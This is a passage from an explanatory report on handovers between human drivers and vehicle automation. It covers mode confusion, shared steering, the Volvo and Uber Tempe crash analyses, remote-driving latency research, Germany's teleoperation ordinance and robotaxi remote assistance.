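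Better displays also help. In an experiment by Eom and colleagues, participants responded to events on the road and then said which mode they thought the car was in. One interface produced twice as much mode confusion as another, and visual feedback greatly reduced the confusion. NHTSA found in older experiments that the most effective signals for handing control to a driver included a non-visual cue. However, Kim and colleagues describe a road study in which drivers missed an accidental switch-off despite a sound and a visual signal. In a trial with 16 drivers and two interfaces, Novakazi traced many errors to what drivers already believed about the system, and concluded that interface design alone would not solve the problem.

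A more ambitious display would show a confidence level, the system's estimate of how reliably it is working. A driver who saw the level falling as the lane markings faded could prepare before the steering switched off. But the level can be high even when the system is wrong. Air France 447's crossbars worked like a crude confidence display, since they disappeared when the data were bad and came back when the computer classed the data as valid again. The BEA believes this made the crossbars more credible to the pilots when following them was dangerous.

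### Confirming a transfer

Pilots are supposed to announce who has the controls so that both know when control has passed. A car can similarly require a deliberate action from the driver and then show that the transfer is complete. This guards against accidental transfers and drivers letting go too soon.

The action for taking control has to match what people expect, though. When Kim and colleagues asked respondents how they would take over after a request, 73 percent said they would put their hands on the wheel, 55 percent would press the brake and 34 percent would press a button (they could choose more than one). If a car accepted only a button press, many drivers would be holding the wheel without yet having control.

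Confirmation can also leave out the most important information, which is what the driver must now do. The Gothenburg drivers knew they had ended Level 3 because they had to hold down two buttons to do it, but three were still unsure which mode came next. A useful confirmation would therefore state the driver's new duties, for example "You are steering and controlling the speed."

Sarter and Woods discuss a stricter version called "management by consent", in which every member of the team, human or machine, must agree to an input before it takes effect. This would make the modes easier to track, but they point out that checking every input defeats the purpose of sharing the work. Checking also takes time, so confirmation before the transfer suits planned handovers. In an emergency, the car can respond at once and confirm afterwards.

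### Sharing the wheel

In most cars with full automatic steering, either the car or the driver has control. Under shared control, both act on the wheel at once, and authority can shift from one to the other over several seconds. A simple version gives the car a share *a* of the authority and the driver the rest:

steering angle = *a* × car's angle + (1 − *a*) × driver's angle

During a handover, *a* might fall steadily from 1 to 0 over four seconds. A driver who jerks the wheel in the first second would have only a small effect on the steering, which should soften the over-reactions that follow sudden takeovers. If the car also applies its force through the wheel, the driver can feel how it is steering. The Air France pilots could not feel each other's inputs through their sidesticks.

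Blending works badly when the car and the driver disagree. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead halfway through the handover, when *a* is 0.5. The car steers 4 degrees left to avoid it and the driver steers 4 degrees right. The result is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 4 = 0, so the car goes straight into an obstacle that either of them would have avoided alone. A designer can prevent this by giving the driver full authority as soon as they steer firmly, but then the handover is sudden again.

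Critics also object that shared control blurs responsibility. If the car hits something while each side has half the authority, it is hard to say who was driving. The survey by Kim and colleagues suggests that drivers already face this ambiguity. Many lane-keeping systems have limited steering power and only assist the driver. The researchers think this may partly explain why respondents said the driver was mainly steering in situations where the system stays on.

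The objection is weaker for Level 2, where the driver is responsible the whole time, no matter how the steering force is divided. It is much stronger for a handover from Level 3, because the driver starts with no duty to watch the road and ends up doing all of the driving. The force on the wheel can change gradually during the handover, but the duty to drive needs to pass at a single moment that the car announces and records.

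## What happens when the person or the machine hesitates?

A driver can look straight at a hazard, know that the car is in Level 2, and still act too late or not at all. Better driver monitoring would not help, because this delay comes after the driver has seen the hazard. An automated system can be similarly delayed when it has detected an object but not yet determined what it is or whether to brake.

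### Watching the car drive into something

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers for Volvo Cars. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a very reliable Level 2 system for 30 minutes while following another car. The lead car then swerved to reveal a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag in the lane. The driver's own car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 percent.

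The researchers had told these drivers that the car had limitations and that they had to supervise it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road, and those required to hold the wheel mostly did. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzed the same 76 drives and found that holding the wheel made no clear difference.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
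|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Object was a balloon car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Object was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

Hitting a garbage bag may be a reasonable choice on a real road, but drivers hit the balloon car about as often.

The object came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the lead car, and reappeared about 3 seconds (60 m) ahead. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching it. But the median low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.1 seconds for the median high-trust driver. At the test's top speed of 70 km/h, a hard stop at 8 m/s² takes about 24 m, so drivers had almost 2 seconds after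 the object reappeared to start braking. None of the drivers who crashed braked, and about half of them never steered.

Ninety-five percent of them said they had expected the car to act. The crash may have influenced their answers, including the trust ratings in the table, because they answered after it happened. They also knew they were in a study on a closed track.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers act when what they see differs from what they predicted. An object ahead looks larger as the car approaches. A driver who expects the car to brake will let the object grow larger before concluding that something is wrong, and by then it may be too late. This differs from mode confusion, since a driver can know which mode the car is in and still overestimate what it will do.

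### Later experiments

In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) used the balloon car again with 48 Volvo employees. Thirty-three rode in what appeared to be a self-driving car, which issued a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before the object. They had a visible 6-second countdown to switch the automation off by holding down two buttons, after which a voice said "Drive the car". The other 15 steered for themselves and used only adaptive cruise control. Nobody in either group crashed.

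If the crash rate had still been 28 percent, the chance of all 33 drivers avoiding the object would have been far below one in a thousand. The request probably helped by giving drivers time to prepare and by making clear that the car would not deal with whatever came next. The cruise-control drivers got no request, but they were already steering and so had less reason to expect the car to steer for them.

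Drivers in other studies have also waited. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested 96 people in a modified Infiniti in Virginia. When a car ahead moved aside to reveal a slow vehicle, several attentive drivers did not brake because they wanted to "see what the car would do". The cruise control could handle the situation, so waiting did no harm. In *Do you trust me?*, after only a couple of hours of driving on public roads, most participants likewise did nothing while their car swerved to avoid a suddenly revealed hazard. These drivers may have judged the car correctly, but the same habit is dangerous when the car has not detected the hazard.

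The delay also appears in simulators. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers made their first relevant maneuver later, and closer to the hazard, with hands-off Level 2 than when driving manually. The evidence for a delay is therefore broader than the evidence for a particular crash rate, which comes from one team's test track.

One bad experience may not solve the problem. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, found that drivers' trust in a simulated Level 3 system fell right after a failure but later recovered fully. Showing drivers the car's planned path may help more. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment in which projecting this path onto the windshield improved takeovers when the system failed without a warning. A driver who sees the path running through a stationary car does not have to wait to find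 out whether the automation will avoid it.

### Startle, surprise and choosing what to do

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise occurs when something doesn't match what a person expected. Experiments with automated cars offer better evidence about surprise than about startle.

*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment in which 32 drivers faced two malfunctions. In one, the automatic steering reached its limit in a bend. Drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to get their hands to the wheel, and all of them entered the oncoming lane. In the other, the car braked for no reason. Pressing the accelerator would have overridden the braking, but 25 of the 32 drivers did not press it. Sixteen drivers had received the kind of information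 found in a car manual, and at least 9 of those 16 must have been among the 25. The information may have helped so little because accelerating is the opposite of what drivers normally do in an emergency.

Drivers can react more slowly even when something they expect does not appear. In *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025) found that drivers in a virtual simulation braked more slowly when their expectations about distractions were not met.

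Drivers also need time to choose a response. In Volvo's experiments, drivers showed visible surprise about 2 seconds later for the bag than for the balloon car, and 83 percent steered to avoid the bag, compared with 97 percent for the car. The bag was smaller, and the need to avoid it was less obvious. Azimi and colleagues found that drivers' control inputs varied more for a moving pedestrian than for a crashed car. A pedestrian may stop or turn back, so the driver may have to change plans partway through.

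### Tempe: 5.6 seconds without a decision

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental automated driving system was travelling at about 44 mph in Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system while a television show streamed on a phone. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

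| Seconds before impact | System's classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | None yet | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
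| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds and system plans a gentle slowdown |
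| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors tracked the pedestrian throughout, but each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object that would stay still or travel along its lane. Those earlier positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road, whatever her classification. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

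The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false detections might otherwise cause violent, needless maneuvers. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

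A driver with the average simulator takeover time of 2.72 seconds would have needed an alert about 3.8 seconds before impact to stop in time. This includes the response time and the distance needed for full braking, which the car would cover in about 1.1 seconds if it didn't slow down. At that point the system had been tracking the pedestrian for 1.8 seconds but still predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, and the alert eventually came too late to help almost any driver.

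The one-second delay mattered less than the 4.4 seconds before it, when the system kept changing its classification and prediction. That was enough time to avoid the crash altogether. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching the system's maximum of 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking under that limit from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

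The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond. The human safeguard therefore failed through inattention, and the system did not compensate because it did not settle on a response.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the crash in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

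### A deadline with a default action

A system that waits until it is certain may wait too long. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gives a general reason in *Buridan's Principle*, named after an imaginary donkey that starves between two bales of hay. The donkey goes to whichever bale it starts near. If its later position depends continuously on where it started, for any time limit there are starting points from which it won't have reached either bale. So no system can be guaranteed to choose between distinct options within a fixed time when the choice is based on a continuous input, though engineers can make long delays extremely unlikely.

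The practical answer is to set a deadline and choose in advance what happens when it passes. A car might ask a person whether it can drive past an object and stop if it gets no answer within 5 seconds. The car must ask while it still has room both to wait and to stop. At speed *v*, with waiting time *T* and braking rate *a*, the distance it needs is:

distance = *vT* + *v*²/2*a*

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) covers 67 m while it waits 5 seconds for the operator to respond, and another 30 m if it then brakes to a stop at a comfortable 3 m/s². It must therefore request a takeover at least 97 m before the point where it has to stop. If it slows by 1 m/s every second while it waits, it needs only about 66 m.

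The same formula shows how long a car can wait before braking. In Tempe, the car was travelling at 44 mph when its system first detected the pedestrian about 107 m ahead. It could have waited about 2 seconds and still stopped in time by braking at 3 m/s², or about 4 seconds by braking at 7 m/s². A 5-second wait would have been too long even at the higher braking rate.

The deadline must also keep running when the system reclassifies an object. A timer that restarted with each new classification would have kept resetting in Tempe, much as Ford's gaze timer did before the San Antonio crash. Counting from the first detection of an unresolved object avoids this.

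Uber's car had a default for planned handovers, such as leaving its mapped area. It alerted the operator in advance, and if the operator did not take over, it sounded a second alert and began to slow down. The UN's ten-second rule for Level 3 cars works on the same principle. The designer also has to decide how the car should handle an answer that arrives just after the deadline. If the car has started to brake, it should treat a late "go ahead" as a new request and check it, since the situation may have changed.

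### When the default triggers too easily

A car that braked by default at every doubtful detection would brake constantly. Whether to brake depends on how likely the hazard is to be real and how bad each mistake would be. If a needless stop does harm *B* and failing to brake for a real hazard does harm *C*, braking does less expected harm when the probability of a real hazard exceeds *B*/(*B* + *C*).

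Suppose a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop. The car should then brake hard whenever the probability of a hazard is above about 0.1 percent, even though nearly all stops near that threshold would be needless. If slowing gently is a tenth as bad as a hard stop and prevents the same harm, it is worthwhile above about 0.01 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a car should start slowing gently while the evidence is weak and brake hard only when the evidence is stronger or less time remains.

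Needless braking can cause crashes when other cars follow closely. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false hard braking. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

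False alarms also affect how people respond to later warnings. Russell and colleagues describe a simulator study in which alarms with no visible cause reduced drivers' trust, but unnecessary alarms about real events on the road did not. Drivers may therefore be more forgiving of a car that slows for a harmless bag than of one that brakes on an empty road.

A stopped car can also block traffic, as robotaxis did in San Francisco while waiting for remote confirmation. A car that stops in a lane still needs a decision about how to continue, so it needs a second deadline, after which it might pull over to the curb if the way is clear.

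## How does a poor connection affect remote driving and robot control?

A remote driver who watches the screen closely, knows who is in control and decides at once can still brake too late, because the video arrives late and the command takes time to reach the car. This delay affects everything a remote driver does, but it matters less in remote assistance.

### Where the delay comes from

Video latency, also called glass-to-glass latency, is the time between the camera capturing a scene and the scene appearing on the operator's screen. Command latency is the time between the operator moving the wheel or pedal and the command reaching the car's steering or brakes. Together, these one-way delays make up the round trip. The table shows an emergency stop from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), using invented but plausible delays.

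| Stage | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Camera captures and processes the image | 40 ms | 0.6 m |
| Car's computer compresses the video | 60 ms | 0.8 m |
| Network carries the video to the operator | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| Operator's computer decodes and displays it | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| Operator reacts and presses the brake | 1,000 ms | 13.9 m |
| Network carries the command to the car | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
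| Brakes build up force | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Total | 1,530 ms | 21.3 m |

The first four stages add up to 300 ms, so the operator sees the car 4.2 m behind its true position. A driver in the car would need the same time to react and brake, but would avoid the other 380 ms of delay, during which the car travels 5.3 m. If both cars then brake at 6 m/s², the remotely driven car is still moving at √(2 × 6 × 5.3), or about 8 m/s (29 km/h), when it reaches the point where the other car stopped.

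A faster network reduces only part of the video delay. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, drove a real Kia Soul remotely over a 5G network. Video latency averaged 202 ms, while the network round trip took 47 ms. If the video took half of that round-trip time to reach the operator, the camera, computers and screen accounted for nearly 180 ms of the delay.

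### Why delay makes steering harder

Delay also causes trouble when there is no emergency. An operator who sees the car drifting steers back, sees no response yet, and steers more. By the time the video shows the response, the car has swung too far the other way.

A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose the car is a distance *x* to one side of its path, and the operator steers it back at a speed of *K* times that distance. With a total delay of *T*, the correction responds to the car's position *T* seconds ago:

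d*x*/d*t* = −*K* × *x*(*t* − *T*)

If *KT* is below about 0.37 (1/e), the error shrinks smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), the car weaves from side to side before settling, and above 1.57 the swings grow. An operator with *K* = 1 per second and 0.35 seconds of reaction lag steers smoothly. Adding a round-trip latency of 300 ms raises *KT* to 0.65, so the car weaves unless the operator reduces *K* to a little over half its original value. The model ignores that real drivers look ahead and anticipate, but it explains why slowing down helps, since a slower car moves sideways more slowly for the same steering angle. It also suggests that how much delay is tolerable depends on how quickly the task needs correcting.

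Robotics researchers encountered this problem long before remote cars. In the 1960s, William Ferrell at MIT had people operate a remote manipulator with delays of up to about 3 seconds. Without being told to, they made a small movement, waited to see its result, and then moved again. This "move and wait" strategy avoids over-correction, but each movement adds one delay, so a task with ten movements and a 3-second round trip takes about 30 seconds longer. The strategy suits a robot arm, which stays where it is while the operator waits, but a car travelling at 50 km/h keeps moving during the delay.

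### The 300-millisecond limit

Engineers often cite 300 ms as the most latency a remote driver can handle. The figure comes largely from a simulator experiment that Neumeier and five colleagues published in 2019. *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) describes it again. Twenty-eight licensed drivers with no training in remote driving drove a slalom between pylons, followed a curving road and parked. The researchers added 0, 150 or 300 ms in each direction, or 0, 300 or 600 ms per round trip, on top of the simulator's own 67 ms.

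| Median result | No added latency | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom: average speed | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Slalom: largest steering angle | 24° | 28° | 35° (the maximum) |
| Slalom: share of time out of lane | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Curving road: average speed | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Parking: average speed | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |
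| Overall workload score | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

Latency had no measurable effect on parking. In the slalom, even the smaller delay made people drive more slowly and steer more sharply. On the curving road, the smaller delay did not measurably worsen lane keeping, but people braked much harder.

Neumeier concludes that trained operators could handle round-trip latency below 300 ms. This is a judgment, because the experiment included no trained operators and tested no constant delay between 0 and 300 ms. According to the 2019 paper's summary, about 300 ms already made driving worse. The experiment also included no other traffic, so it could not show whether people would avoid a pedestrian.

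The number has changed meaning as others have repeated it. Slides from the same year, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019), turned a tolerable latency of 300 ms into a network requirement of 250 ms. A 2026 summary of the experiment reports that 150 ms did no significant harm and 300 ms did, without mentioning that these delays applied in each direction. A reader could easily mistake them for round-trip figures and so underestimate the actual delay by half.

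### Newer experiments and other machines

That summary comes from *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), a study in which 25 people remotely drove a simulated car past construction sites, pedestrians and a faulty railroad crossing. The simulator took 413 ms to show the result of a steering movement before the researchers added any delay, so even the best condition was well above 300 ms. The worst was about 700 ms.

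Drivers made more steering corrections with 300 ms of added latency than with 100 ms. They also crashed 2.29 times as often, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 7.55, so the difference could be due to chance. With good video, average speed at the longer delay stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition, but average speed is a poor guide to safety if the danger lies in rare crashes. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also propose using heart rate to predict overload, but their results table must contain an error, because it shows both heart rate and the time between heartbeats rising with latency.

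With a ground robot, performance declined at shorter delays. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 10 people to steer a simulated mobile robot with a joystick. They delayed only the commands, by 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100. Participants drove more slowly and strayed further from the path as the delay grew, and the first statistically clear drop in performance between neighboring steps came between 200 and 300 ms. With more participants, a smaller delay might have made a clear difference too. Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of 400 ms because speed and brain activity changed little beyond it, but this is an odd limit because performance had already declined by that point.

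Slower tasks can tolerate longer delays. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), participants used a robot that steers instruments through blood vessels. They reached the target in 30 of 32 attempts with a one-way delay of 15 ms, and in the same number with 300 ms. Average errors per attempt rose from 0.56 to 0.84. An operator can pause such an instrument, as Ferrell's participants paused their manipulator.

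Delays can be much longer outside standard laboratory set-ups. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) describes a paralyzed man who drove a car remotely using a brain implant. The average lag between command and visible movement was 200 ms in a simulated town, 750 ms on a real obstacle course and 1,333 ms at the Mcity test site. His scores fell as the lag grew (a correlation of −0.95), but the courses also differed, so the lag may not have been the only cause.

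These experiments do not support a single safe threshold for delay. Performance declined at different delays in different tasks, and a researcher who tests only 0, 300 and 600 ms cannot tell where between those values a decline begins. Most of the experiments measured how smoothly people drove, and none was large enough to measure how often they would hit someone.

### Varying delay, missing data and poor pictures

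Operators can learn how far ahead to think when the delay is constant, but variation in latency, known as jitter, makes this harder. A receiver can hide jitter by holding each image until even a slow one would have arrived. If images take 40 to 120 ms to cross the network, showing each one 120 ms after it was sent makes the motion steady, but most images are then shown later than necessary.

*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work showing that operators cope better with short, stable delays than with highly variable ones, but the evidence is mixed. Neumeier and colleagues could not confirm that changing latency was worse than constant latency, partly because they tested the two on different roads. Nine of their 28 drivers complained of unpredictable delays when the latency was constant at 600 ms. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots*,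 average time was longest with 20 ms of jitter, and it was shorter with 80 ms than with almost none.

Networks also lose packets, the small units in which data travel. The system can request a lost packet again, which adds delay, or do without it, which may leave the image damaged or frozen. A frozen image of an empty road can look like live video, so the display should show how old the image is. If a steering command is lost, the car may keep following the previous one.

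Driving can degrade the connection. *Remote driving of autonomous vehicles*, from CTS, the University of Minnesota's transportation research center, reports tests on commercial 5G networks in Minneapolis. A car could send one video stream, but latency rose when the car drove faster or switched between base stations. Extra streams, especially from lidar, which measures distance with lasers, could strain the network.

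When network capacity runs short, the car can compress the video more, which removes detail. Neumeier asked people to rate clips of ten road scenes at five quality levels, and analyzed 70 people's answers. For eight scenes, at least one level seemed good enough to drive by, and the estimated minimum data rate was between 280 and 832 kbit/s. For rain at night and rain at dawn or dusk, no level was good enough. The participants only watched the clips, and someone driving might need a better picture.

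Improving video quality can also increase latency, because a sharper picture contains more data. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found that with 300 ms of added latency, drivers kept close to their best-case speed with video at 2,000 kbit/s, but could not show the same at 500 kbit/s. When video is delayed, an operator may therefore be better off with a clear picture than a blurred one, though the study doesn't show how much sharper the picture must be to make up for an extra 100 ms of delay.

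### Predictive displays, lower speeds and spare links

A predictive display compensates for delayed video by marking the car's estimated current position on the picture. The computer calculates this position from the car's last reported speed and the commands already on their way to it. Neumeier cites work by Chucholowski showing that such a display can help drivers cope with delay.

The display can predict the car's movement much better than other people's. A cyclist travelling at 20 km/h moves 1.7 m in 300 ms, and may turn in that time. The display can't show a child who has just run out from behind a van, because its predictions are based on a picture taken before the child appeared.

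Driving more slowly helps with every kind of hazard. In the emergency stop above, a remote driver going 45 km/h would stop in the same distance as a driver in the car going 50, despite the extra 380 ms. Neumeier developed an algorithm that recommends lower speeds based on the current latency, the braking distance, the gap to the car ahead and the curves in the road. But when latency jumps, slowing from 80 to 64 km/h at a gentle 3 m/s² still takes 1.5 seconds and about 30 m.

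A second network connection helps if the first fails. If each connection is down 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both are down only 0.01 percent of the time. The real figure will be higher because the two mobile networks' antennas may share a mast or a power supply, and a tunnel can block both signals. Remote driving companies can also restrict driving to roads where measurements show good coverage.

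### Letting the machine close the loop

Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed a more thorough remedy in 1967, which they called supervisory control. The person sets a goal, and a computer on the robot continuously senses and corrects its movements, which engineers call closing the loop. The delay then makes the robot wait longer for its next goal, but it no longer destabilizes every movement. Remote assistance for driverless cars follows the same principle. This approach works only as far as the machine can carry out the goal safely by itself.

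*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes a ground vehicle whose operator can set a heading and speed, which a neural network helps the vehicle follow. Without this help, at a walking pace of 1.2 m/s and 500 ms of latency, the vehicle's inner wheel ended up 15 cm over the lane border on a banked road. The vehicle travels only 60 cm in 500 ms, so low speed alone was not enough to keep it in its lane. With help, the deviations grew with speed and latency but were much smaller.

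### Germany's 0.2-second rule

Germany has turned several of these remedies into law. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 1, 2025, and expires on November 30, 2030. It normally limits the round-trip latency of video and commands to 0.2 seconds in total, not counting the operator's reaction time or the time the brakes need to act. In the 5G experiment, the car's video latency alone would have exceeded this limit.

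Exceeding the limit does not end the drive. The control station must alert the operator and display a lower speed, at which the car travels no farther during the longer delay than it did in 0.2 seconds:

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 / latency in seconds

At 50 km/h with a latency of 0.25 seconds, the adjusted speed is 40 km/h. If the latency is still too high after the car slows, the calculation starts again from the new speed. A car at 80 km/h with a steady latency of 0.25 seconds would have to slow to 64, then 51, then 41 km/h, continuing until the connection improves. This is much stricter than keeping the stopping distance constant.

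The ordinance limits remote driving to 80 km/h. The operator's screen must show the measured latency, the car's path and its full stopping distance, including the distance added by the delay. The station may show the latency as an estimated position or path in the video, which is a form of predictive display. The data link must have backups.

The Bundesministerium für Verkehr treats the remote operator as the legal driver. The operator must be in Germany and may drive only one vehicle at a time. The remote driving station must check that the operator is present and attentive, much like a driver monitoring system in a car. If the operator leaves or ignores the station's warnings, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

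The 0.2-second limit may be stricter than necessary on quiet streets or too loose near pedestrians. Vehicle owners must commission independent research into the ordinance's effects and submit a final report 36 months after registering the vehicle, so the first may not arrive before late 2028.

### When the link is lost

A car can detect a lost link by checking for regular messages from the control station and treating the link as failed if none arrives within a time limit the designer chooses. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 m without control during a 250 ms wait and 13.9 m during a one-second wait. A shorter limit is safer when the link has really failed, but it causes more needless stops when the network is only briefly interrupted.

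If the connection fails, the car has to stop without the operator's help. One solution is to calculate a stopping path continuously while the link works and show it on the operator's screen. The operator drives so that the path stays clear, and if the link fails, the car follows it to a stop. At 50 km/h, with a 250 ms wait before braking at 6 m/s², the path must be at least 20 m long. This requires much less automation than finding a safe place to pull over, but somebody can still step into the path after the last picture has reached the operator.

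Germany's ordinance requires the car to detect a lost connection and reach a minimal risk condition on its own without endangering others. The function that stops the car need not be capable of highly automated driving. The car must also have an emergency braking system separate from that function.

Drone pilots plan for lost links before takeoff. A typical procedure has the drone fly to a preset point, circle there while it tries to reconnect, and then land at a chosen site. Larger drones in US airspace can also transmit transponder code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that the link is lost. Many small drones return to where they took off, and they can hit a building or tree on the way if the pilot has set the return height too low.

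Unlike an aircraft, a car cannot circle while it waits for a signal, and stopping in a lane may put it in the way of traffic. Under the German rules, remote driving can resume only after someone has identified and fixed the cause of the stop. If the car has stopped somewhere without a signal, a person may have to go there and drive it away.

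## How do remote assistants help driverless vehicles, and where does that help fail?

Most robotaxi companies avoid the problems of remote driving by using remote assistance instead. But too many vehicles can need help at once, and a remote assistant can give a wrong answer. Both happened to Waymo within a month, in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Austin in January 2026.

### From a question to the next move

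When an automated driving system encounters something ambiguous, such as cones that may or may not close its lane, it sends a question to an assistance center. A person there views the scene through the vehicle's cameras and other sensors. At Waymo, software assigns each question to an available agent certified to answer that kind. The agent answers, then returns to a pool until the next question, which may come from any car in the fleet.

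According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's agents do not watch the cars between requests. They are therefore decision-makers rather than supervisors in Koopman's scheme, and the car has to detect problems itself.

Some questions are trivial, such as whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty, but others affect where the vehicle goes. Motional's robotaxi stops safely and sends a remote agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or replace it, for example with two lane changes that take the car around a blocked pickup area.

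The vehicle then checks the answer against what its sensors detect and decides whether to act on it. In one example from Waymo, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, then rejoined the road when the agent suggested it.

The vehicle also needs a plan for when no remote assistant answers. According to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a driverless Aurora truck that got no answer would carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. If Motional's staff can't solve a problem remotely, the car stays stopped and the company may send someone to it.

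Control therefore stays with the vehicle, with a few exceptions. As a last resort, Tesla's remote staff can take over a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported in February that the company had never used the tool outside training.

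### Senator Markey's inquiry

On February 3, 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. His office published the findings on March 31 in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). None of the seven companies disclosed how often their remote staff help their vehicles.

The companies did describe their latencies and what their staff may do, though not all of them gave figures.

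| Company | Reported latency | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None given | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms one-way; worst case 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms one-way | No |
| Tesla | None given | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Median one-way: 150 ms for US centers, 250 ms for centers abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
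| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | No |

Waymo says in its letter that its figures are one-way. The round trips would take about 300 and 500 ms if the delay were the same in both directions, but these are only rough estimates because Motional's figures show that the two directions can differ greatly.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compares these one-way figures with the 300 ms often cited for remote driving, but that 300 ms is for a round trip. The senator's staff acknowledge that nobody has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Using an agent abroad adds about 200 ms to the round trip, which would be 4 percent of a 5-second exchange.

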